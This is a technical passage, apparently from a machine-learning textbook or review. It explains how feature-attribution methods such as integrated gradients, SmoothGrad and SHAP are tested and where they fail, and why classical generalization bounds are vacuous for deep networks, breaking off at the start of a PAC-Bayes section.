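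Features can be training examples as well as parts of the input. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10 training images in this way, using the results of 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained on random halves of the data. The method found near-duplicate images whose combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

ProxySPEX also scored 96 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each run set a random group of heads to zero and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. A run took 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, so 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours. Removing the heads that ProxySPEX marked as unimportant left the model answering more of the remaining questions correctly than removing heads chosen with a lasso.

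## Gradient-based attribution, and how attributions are tested

Attribution by removing features takes thousands of runs of the model on a long input, whereas computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many features there are. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and one backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to each. A heat map of these derivatives is called a saliency map.

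In a linear model, the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is that feature's coefficient, which is the same for every input. In a deep network, the derivative gives only the effect of a tiny change to the feature, which can be very different from what the feature contributed to the output.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose a network with a single input computes

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

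Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0. This problem is called saturation. An image classifier may saturate when a photograph shows a whole dog, because a slightly clearer ear no longer changes the result.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

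IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the slope is 0 throughout, so the score is 0. Both scores satisfy completeness, because f(2) − f(0) = 1 and f(2) − f(1.5) = 0. How much the input matters therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with.

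Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used 25. With 25 equally spaced points, the last of them at the input, the example gives 0.96 instead of 1. An analyst can check whether there are enough points by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′).

A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Fixed replacement values have the same problem. One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines, such as random training examples. If the baselines in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average score is 0.25, which is how far the output lies above its average over the baselines. The scores then don't depend on one arbitrary baseline, but the analyst still has to choose the distribution of baselines.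 Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and recommend reporting them with the scores.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradients can also change sharply between nearly identical inputs. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Moving x by about 0.003 can take the slope from one extreme to the other. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input), have a similar problem, and their gradients statistically resemble noise.

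Someone can exploit this sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which tiny changes produced almost any desired saliency map while hardly affecting the prediction.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of N copies of the input, each with random noise gⱼ added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + gⱼ)

For the wavy function, averaging the slope over infinitely many noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of 0.003, would give a value between 0.89 and 1.11. With 15 copies, the number Hooker and colleagues used, the typical error is still about 1.8. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies, which would remove much of the gradient's speed advantage.

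SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the earlier example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes only 2% of the copies below 1, where the slope is not zero, so the score is 0.02. More noise would raise the score, but the score would then also reflect the network's behaviour further from x = 2.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

Many users want to know what would happen if they changed a feature. An applicant who was refused a loan might ask whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing on questions like this.

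The theorem applies to attributions that are complete and linear, which include both SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity lets an analyst compute an ensemble's attributions tree by tree. The theorem also requires a set of possible models rich enough to contain functions that bend several times, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

The idea of the proof is to find two models that have the same scores but behave in opposite ways. Suppose there is one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

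- Model A outputs 0 until x = 1, then rises with a slope of 1.
- Model B rises from 0 with a slope of 1 until x = 1.5, then falls with a slope of −1.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But increasing x raises A's output and lowers B's. A rule that uses only the score must predict "rises" with the same probability p for both models. It is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

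The same construction works for a score of any size, as long as the function has room to change between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input. For a model with more features, one can add a separate function for each, and linearity allows each feature's score to be set separately. With many baselines, the two functions need the same average over the baselines instead of the same value at one point.

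Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to predicting a model's local behaviour, finding spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For A and B, comparing the outputs at 2 and 2.1 is enough. To estimate how often an increase helps across many similar inputs, the analyst can sample them at random. An estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, needs at most about 740 sampled inputs, and about 18,000 are enough for 1 percentage point. These sample sizes don't depend on how many features the model has, although each question needs its own sample.

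The theorem shows that the scores can't rule out behaviour like that of A and B, not that trained networks often behave this way. If the analyst knows that a model is linear, the sign of an IG score and the direction from the baseline show whether the slope is positive or negative. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and they correctly distinguish A from B for small enough changes. Scores from complete methods are still a correct way to divide up the difference from the baseline, if that is all the user wants to know.

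Other impossibility results don't assume such flexible models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns models that are about equally good but rank two correlated features in opposite orders, as can happen when they are trained with different seeds. Any single ranking that puts one feature above the other is wrong for some of these models, so the ranking must either leave the two features tied or change with the model.

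### Randomising the weights

These results show what attribution scores can't guarantee, but not how well a method works on an ordinary network. Nobody knows the correct scores for such a network, so researchers test whether a method's scores have the properties that correct scores should have.

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. At each stage, they compared the new saliency maps with the originals. They used an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST (small images of clothes).

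When the network's weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients changed substantially. So did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, which produces clean maps that look convincing. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither a network nor training data.

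The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation between the absolute scores was still high. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself shapes the map.

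They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. Someone looking only at the maps could have taken them for a sensible explanation.

Later studies questioned the weight-randomisation test itself. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that random noise passes it with some of the best possible scores. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, depends on the covariance between patches of the attribution maps before and after randomisation, and this covariance is zero for independent noise. Noisy gradients therefore have an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

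Binder and colleagues also point out that a correct map should sometimes stay partly the same after weights are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a 34-layer ResNet, the outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed significantly correlated with the original outputs.

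They then ranked the same methods by a different test, which replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the weight test. Blurred patches are also unlike the training data, so this test doesn't settle which ranking is right.

The results of a sanity check also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise only one of them. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. In the original test, the only object in the picture determined the label, so a correct map could look like the output of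 an edge detector. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the results depend on how the new random weights are chosen.

Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer that classifies images using separate contributions from each patch. The maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support this conclusion, because a map of random noise would also have passed. Failing the test is more informative, at least when the map stays the same after every layer is randomised.

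### Removing pixels and retraining

If a method ranks pixels correctly, removing those at the top should destroy more information than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues tested this with a procedure they called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
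4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with that of removing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets, which took 1,350 training runs. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen grey patches may misclassify images that contain them, whichever pixels the patches cover. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the modified images still reached 63.53%.

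An experiment on artificial data, in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, confirmed the difference that retraining makes. Features were removed in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

On the photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients ranked pixels no better than random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, gave worse rankings than a single map. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or using their variance across the copies, gave rankings far better than random. A pixel whose gradient is 3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half has an average of 0 but an average square of 9. The better methods therefore find pixels to which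 the network is sensitive in either direction, but they don't show whether a pixel supports the prediction.

Like other tests that retrain the network, ROAR doesn't show what the original network used, because the retrained network can rely on pixels that the original didn't use. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If the greyed-out pixels exactly cover a bird, the retrained network may recognise the bird from the shape of the grey patch.

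The test also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, the retrained network's accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM did much better. It also did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the two were similar once that method's maps were smoothed. Blurring a map can't add information about the network. It probably improves the score because the test then removes whole patches, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours of almost the same colour. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) finds the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. A good ROAR score may therefore reflect a map's smoothness more than how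 well it identifies the pixels the network uses.

### Disagreement between methods

Users often run several methods and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly didn't mind differences in the size of the scores, but cared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

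Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position. If one method ranks income, debt and age as the top three, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is ⅓. The researchers applied the measures to six attribution methods, four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement for every type of model and data.

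They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One interviewee described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy had counted towards refusal according to one method and against refusal according to another. The interviewee thought the prediction could be trusted under the first explanation but not under the second. Someone who keeps the explanation that matches their expectations won't notice when a model works in an unexpected way.

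Disagreement doesn't always mean that a method has failed. Suppose a model outputs x₁ · x₂², the baseline is 0 and both features are 1. The three methods below all compute what they are supposed to:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. Integrated gradients raises both features together, and the Shapley value switches each one on completely, in either order. A user who knows which of these changes matters can choose a method, but the difference between the numbers doesn't help with that choice.

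Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that their explanations are accurate, because the methods can share the same flaw. Developers can also train a network to produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, so that the network learns to make different methods give similar explanations. This removes the user's confusion but doesn't show that the explanations are right.

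### Planted answers

Researchers can test an attribution method by building a task in which they know which features matter, as with the images of two objects or the 16 artificial features. A method that misses those features clearly has a problem, but one that finds a digit next to a shape may still fail on a photograph, where the evidence overlaps and no one knows which parts the network uses.

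A planted answer can also be wrong, because it describes the data, and the trained network may use the data in another way. Suppose the label is y, the first feature is y plus some noise, and the second feature is that noise alone. The second feature doesn't help predict the label by itself, so a researcher might treat any credit it gets as a mistake. But subtracting it from the first feature gives the label exactly, and a network that does this depends completely on the second feature.

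### Testing attributions inside a language model

Interventions avoid this difficulty by changing the trained network itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for the seventh layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually interpret such features by reading the texts that activate them most, which does not show what the features do.

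Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, or small classifiers, to judge from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was a logistic regression with 76% accuracy, and the other was a network with 32 hidden units and 74% accuracy. They scored the features' contributions to each probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline. As simple comparisons, they used the logistic regression's weights and the size of the network's first-layer weights.

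They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the measured effects. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Effect with its sign |
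|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP, IG and gradient × input (identical here) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | Weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network | IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Small network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.01 | No sign |

The attribution methods were somewhat better than the logistic regression's weights at finding features with large effects, but their correlations with the measured effects were low. None of the methods predicted whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative, although the weights did so fairly well. For the small network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects, so their agreement would have given false confidence in them.

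The poor result for direction has a simpler explanation, at least for the logistic regression. In that model, each feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its average activation in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so chance determines the sign of the difference and therefore the sign of the score. Averaging signed scores causes this problem, which would have affected any method that measures contributions from an average baseline.

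Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them by setting features to zero in 100 sentences. Among features that were active in a sentence, SHAP's average correlation with the signed effect was 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the small network. Its average correlation with the size of the effect was 0.20 and 0.08, respectively. These correlations are still low, but the scores explain the probes, while the interventions measure changes in GPT-2's own choice of words. A feature can be useful to a probe without affecting that choice, so even perfect explanations of the probes might have done poorly.

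They also created test cases with known answers by editing sentences, either deleting the one word that carried the sentiment or adding a clause that expressed one. They then checked whether each method gave a higher score to a feature whose activation had changed than to one whose activation hadn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For added clauses, SHAP was right 79% of the time and the probe's weights 61%. For deleted words, the figures were 52% and 50%, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of these pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so none stands out. Their results cover one small model, one layer and one task, and nobody has yet shown whether larger models behave the same way.

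## Why bounds based on model size are vacuous for deep networks

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound that limits a classifier's error to 15 is vacuous. Classical bounds are often vacuous for deep networks because they must hold for every model that training could have produced.

### A finite set of models

Suppose training picks a model from a finite set H, chosen before anyone sees the data. A single model h in this set has a true error rate R(h) and an error rate R̂(h) on n independent training examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by much:

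P( R(h) − R̂(h) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples, the chance that a given model's true error is more than one percentage point above its training error is at most 1 in 22,000. The union bound extends this to every model that training might pick, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any model in H has a gap above ε is therefore at most |H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

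R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ) for every h in H

A million 32-bit parameters have 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most √(22,000,000/100,000), or about 15. Storing each parameter in a single bit would only reduce the bound to 2.6. With 32 bits, reducing the bound to 1 takes 11 million examples, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1.1 billion.

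The formula also gives the largest model size for which the bound guarantees a given gap. For a gap of at most 0.1 with 50,000 examples, ln|H| + ln 20 can be at most 2 × 50,000 × 0.1² = 1,000. Since ln 20 is about 3, ln|H| can be at most about 997, which is 1,438 bits, or about 180 bytes. That is enough for only 44 parameters of 32 bits each.

Language models have much more training data. For 7 billion 16-bit parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the formula would limit the gap in the rate of wrong next-token predictions to 0.14 if the tokens were independent. But tokens from the same document are not independent, and if each document of 1,000 tokens counts as one example, the limit rises to 4.4. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a loss with a fixed range, but the usual training loss of a language model has no upper limit, as Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) point out in *Prompts Generalize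 with Low Data*.

The bound is so loose partly because it counts two parameter settings as different models even if they differ only in the last digit of one value and make the same predictions.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

If the parameters can be any real numbers, H is infinite and the formula gives no limit. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem avoids this problem by counting the label patterns a class can produce instead of the models in it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label everything to the right of a threshold positive has VC dimension 1, because it can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

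A class with VC dimension d produces at most (er/d)ᵈ patterns on r examples if r is at least d. If we substitute this bound into Vapnik and Chervonenkis's complexity term, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is below 1 only for VC dimensions up to about 1,100. For VC dimensions of 100,000 or more, the term is 3.3, the same as for open sets.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels on the inputs in the dataset:

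E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and h(xᵢ) is the label that model h gives to input xᵢ, also −1 or 1. The average is 0 for a single model and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. The threshold rule can perfectly match three of the four possible labellings of two points, and its best score on the fourth is 0, so its Rademacher complexity on two points is 0.75. On 10,000 points, it is at most 0.043.

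For a two-class problem, the standard bound on the true error is the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus a small allowance for chance. Rademacher complexity can be much lower than VC dimension because it depends on the actual inputs, whereas VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of inputs. It also works for models with numerical outputs. But if a network can fit random labels on its training inputs, neither measure gives a useful bound.

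### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can fit random labels. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label from the dataset's ten classes, then trained four networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, using the same settings as for the true labels. They also tried a larger network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies for networks trained without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

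| Network and dataset | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |
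| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could also fit images made of random noise.

The small Inception network has the same architecture, inputs and number of examples whether it is trained on true or random labels. A bound that depends only on these and on the training error must therefore give the same value for both runs. That value must be at least 0.90 to hold for the run with random labels, but the generalisation gap with true labels was 0.14.

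Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network first projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide. Each hidden unit then adds a bend just before one of the points, and its weight sets the output at that point without changing the output at earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the tested networks had.

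The experiment shows that networks can memorise their training data, but not that they do so when the labels are true. Deep networks are also not the only models that can fit random labels and still learn well from true ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training labels exactly with a linear method and still had a test error of only 1.2%. The experiment does not rule out bounds that use the weights found by training, since these can differ between true and random labels.

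Explicit regularisation could in principle shrink the class enough to make the older bounds informative. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, but the other networks still fitted them. Inception v3 reached 91% accuracy on random ImageNet labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

### Bounds from weights and margins

The margin of an example is the network's output for the correct label minus its highest output for any other label. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that combines margins with the size of the weights. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for chance, it is

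true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + ‖X‖·C / (γn)

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths. C is the spectral complexity, which for a ReLU network is

C = ( Π sᵢ ) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The spectral norm sᵢ is the most layer i can stretch any vector. The quantity bᵢ is the sum, over the layer's units, of the distance between each unit's weights and a reference value such as zero. If the layers stretch differences only a little and the margins are wide, small changes to the weights don't change any predictions. The proof can then count many similar networks as one.

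Margins mean little on their own, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. With zero as the reference, this also doubles C, so C/γ stays the same.

If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms grows exponentially with depth, from 32 for five layers to about a million for twenty. The product is how much the network would stretch an input if every layer stretched it by the maximum amount, which need not happen. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4.

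Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. After they divided the margins by the spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, so this bound can distinguish the two cases. They used the bound to compare networks, not to guarantee an error rate. By the same measure, CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, looked as hard with its true labels as CIFAR-10 did with random ones.

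Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write out a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. Its complexity term is proportional to

(B·d·√h / (γ√n)) · Π sᵢ · √( Σ (fᵢ/sᵢ)² )

for d layers of width h, where B is the largest input length and fᵢ is how far layer i's weights moved from their initial values. Suppose a network has five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training examples. If B and γ are both 10 and every sᵢ and fᵢ is 2, this comes to about 47, before constants and logarithmic factors.

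More training data may not tighten these bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of this shape on MNIST subsets of different sizes, stopping when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples, n, grew, test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least about 4.8. With more data, the weights moved further from their starting point, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. These results are for networks trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better when the batches were larger.

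### A good classifier with no useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected a deeper problem with uniform convergence, the requirement that training error be close to true error for a whole set of models at once. To make the bound as tight as possible, they kept only the models that the training algorithm actually produces, and let the bound ignore an unlikely fraction δ of datasets. They then constructed a case where it still fails:

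1. Each input has a signal and D coordinates of noise, where D is much larger than n. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (−1 or 1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian, with an average squared length of 32.
2. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, so its weights are the sum of every training input times its label.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on only about 0.004% of new inputs.
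4. On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, so the classifier fits the training data.
5. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y. The classifier gets every one of these altered examples wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude some datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most ¼, the bound has to hold for both the original and the altered version of at least half of all datasets. It must therefore hold for a classifier whose true error is almost 0 but whose error on a dataset that isn't excluded is 1. No such bound can be much lower than 1, although the classifier's actual generalisation gap is tiny.

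Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even with about 60,000 training points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training data. This test is possible with spheres because the moved points follow the same distribution as the originals. Nobody has an equivalent way to alter photographs, so the conjecture is harder to test on real data.

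The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the error on a dataset can be above or below the true error. A guarantee for new data only needs to limit how far it can be below. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't cover purely one-sided bounds, but say that existing techniques are in effect two-sided. They also don't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

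In classical learning theory, a class of classifiers is learnable for every possible distribution only if uniform convergence holds. This doesn't contradict their example, because one algorithm can do well on one simple distribution even if the class isn't learnable for every distribution.

### Bounding a simpler model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained model h with a surrogate Q that depends less closely on the training data, and split the expected gap into three parts:

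gap of h = (true error of h − true error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h)

Only the middle part needs a uniform bound, and other arguments can limit the rest.

In one of their examples, an input is a string of binary digits and the label depends on whether at most half of them are ones. The trained classifier is wrong only on inputs made by flipping every digit of a training input, and only if the flipped input isn't also in the training set. With 40 digits and 1,000 examples, its true error is at most one in a billion. A uniform bound on its error is still close to 1, because flipping every input in the training set gives an equally likely dataset, and the classifier gets nearly all of that dataset wrong.

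For every new prediction, the surrogate randomly redraws the first k digits of each training input. This doesn't change the expected true error, but the surrogate rarely misclassifies the opposites. With k = 20, the formula bounds the original classifier's expected gap by 0.007.

Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the surrogate is the same regression trained on labels without noise. In both cases, building the surrogate requires knowing how the data were generated, which nobody knows for photographs or text. Their reply shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but it does not provide a bound that we could calculate for a typical deep network.

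Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the model and then test it on new data, so that Hoeffding's inequality only has to hold for that one model. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses validation data to get non-vacuous guarantees.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also treat the model as fixed. They pass the internal activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B through a sparse autoencoder and apply the finite-class formula to the possible choices of active features. About 10,000 features replace up to billions of parameters, and the bound beats random guessing with about 50,000 evaluation samples. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly would give a tighter bound, but they want to link generalisation to the model's internal structure. Because the bound takes the trained weights as given,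 it can't explain why training found weights that generalise.

### Whether deep learning needs a new theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers had not yet found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls it a puzzle why they generalise, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) says there was still no satisfactory explanation.

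Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that theory from decades ago already covers deep networks, as long as it accounts for training's preference for some solutions over others. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each term that increases with its power. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but if the data lie on a line, it fits something close to a line. Counting the patterns it could produce would not capture this preference.

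The corresponding bound gives each model h a weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1:

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof is the same as for the finite set, except that each model h gets P(h)·δ of the permitted failure probability δ instead of an equal share. If P(h) is the same for every model, the result is the earlier formula. If P(h) is larger for models with shorter descriptions, a network with millions of parameters can have a small bound, provided it compresses well. Researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for large networks in this way and with related PAC-Bayes methods.

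This bound also passes the random-label test. There are 10 to the power 50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images, so whatever the weights, a network that fits a random labelling will almost always have a P(h) of around 10 to the power −50,000 or less. The bound is then at least √(½·ln 10), or about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that memorised random labels. The bound can still be small for a network that learned from true labels.

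Nagarajan and Kolter's result still applies, because it covers bounds that give each model its own value. Replacing δ with δ/2 makes Wilson's bound two-sided, so it must be nearly vacuous for most of the classifiers in their linear example, for any choice of P(h). Those classifiers contain a lot of noise from the training data, and their exact weights don't compress. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a simpler classifier with a small bound, but that bound would not apply to the original classifier.

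Wilson's argument therefore depends on how much real trained networks can be compressed without changing their predictions much. He cites evidence that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, and suggests that solutions which fit the data and compress well take up more of the parameter space as networks grow. But he says it is an open question why the preference for such solutions gets stronger with size. His bound can guarantee that a compressible network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training finds such a network.

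## Bounds for compressed or randomised networks

Wilson's bound is small only for a network with a high prior probability P(h), which trained networks rarely have. Their weights have no short description at full precision, and a continuous prior, such as a normal distribution, gives any single setting of the weights a probability of zero. Researchers therefore either compress the network until its description is short or replace it with random draws from a region of similar networks. The guarantee then usually applies to the altered network, not the original trained one.

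### The PAC-Bayes bound

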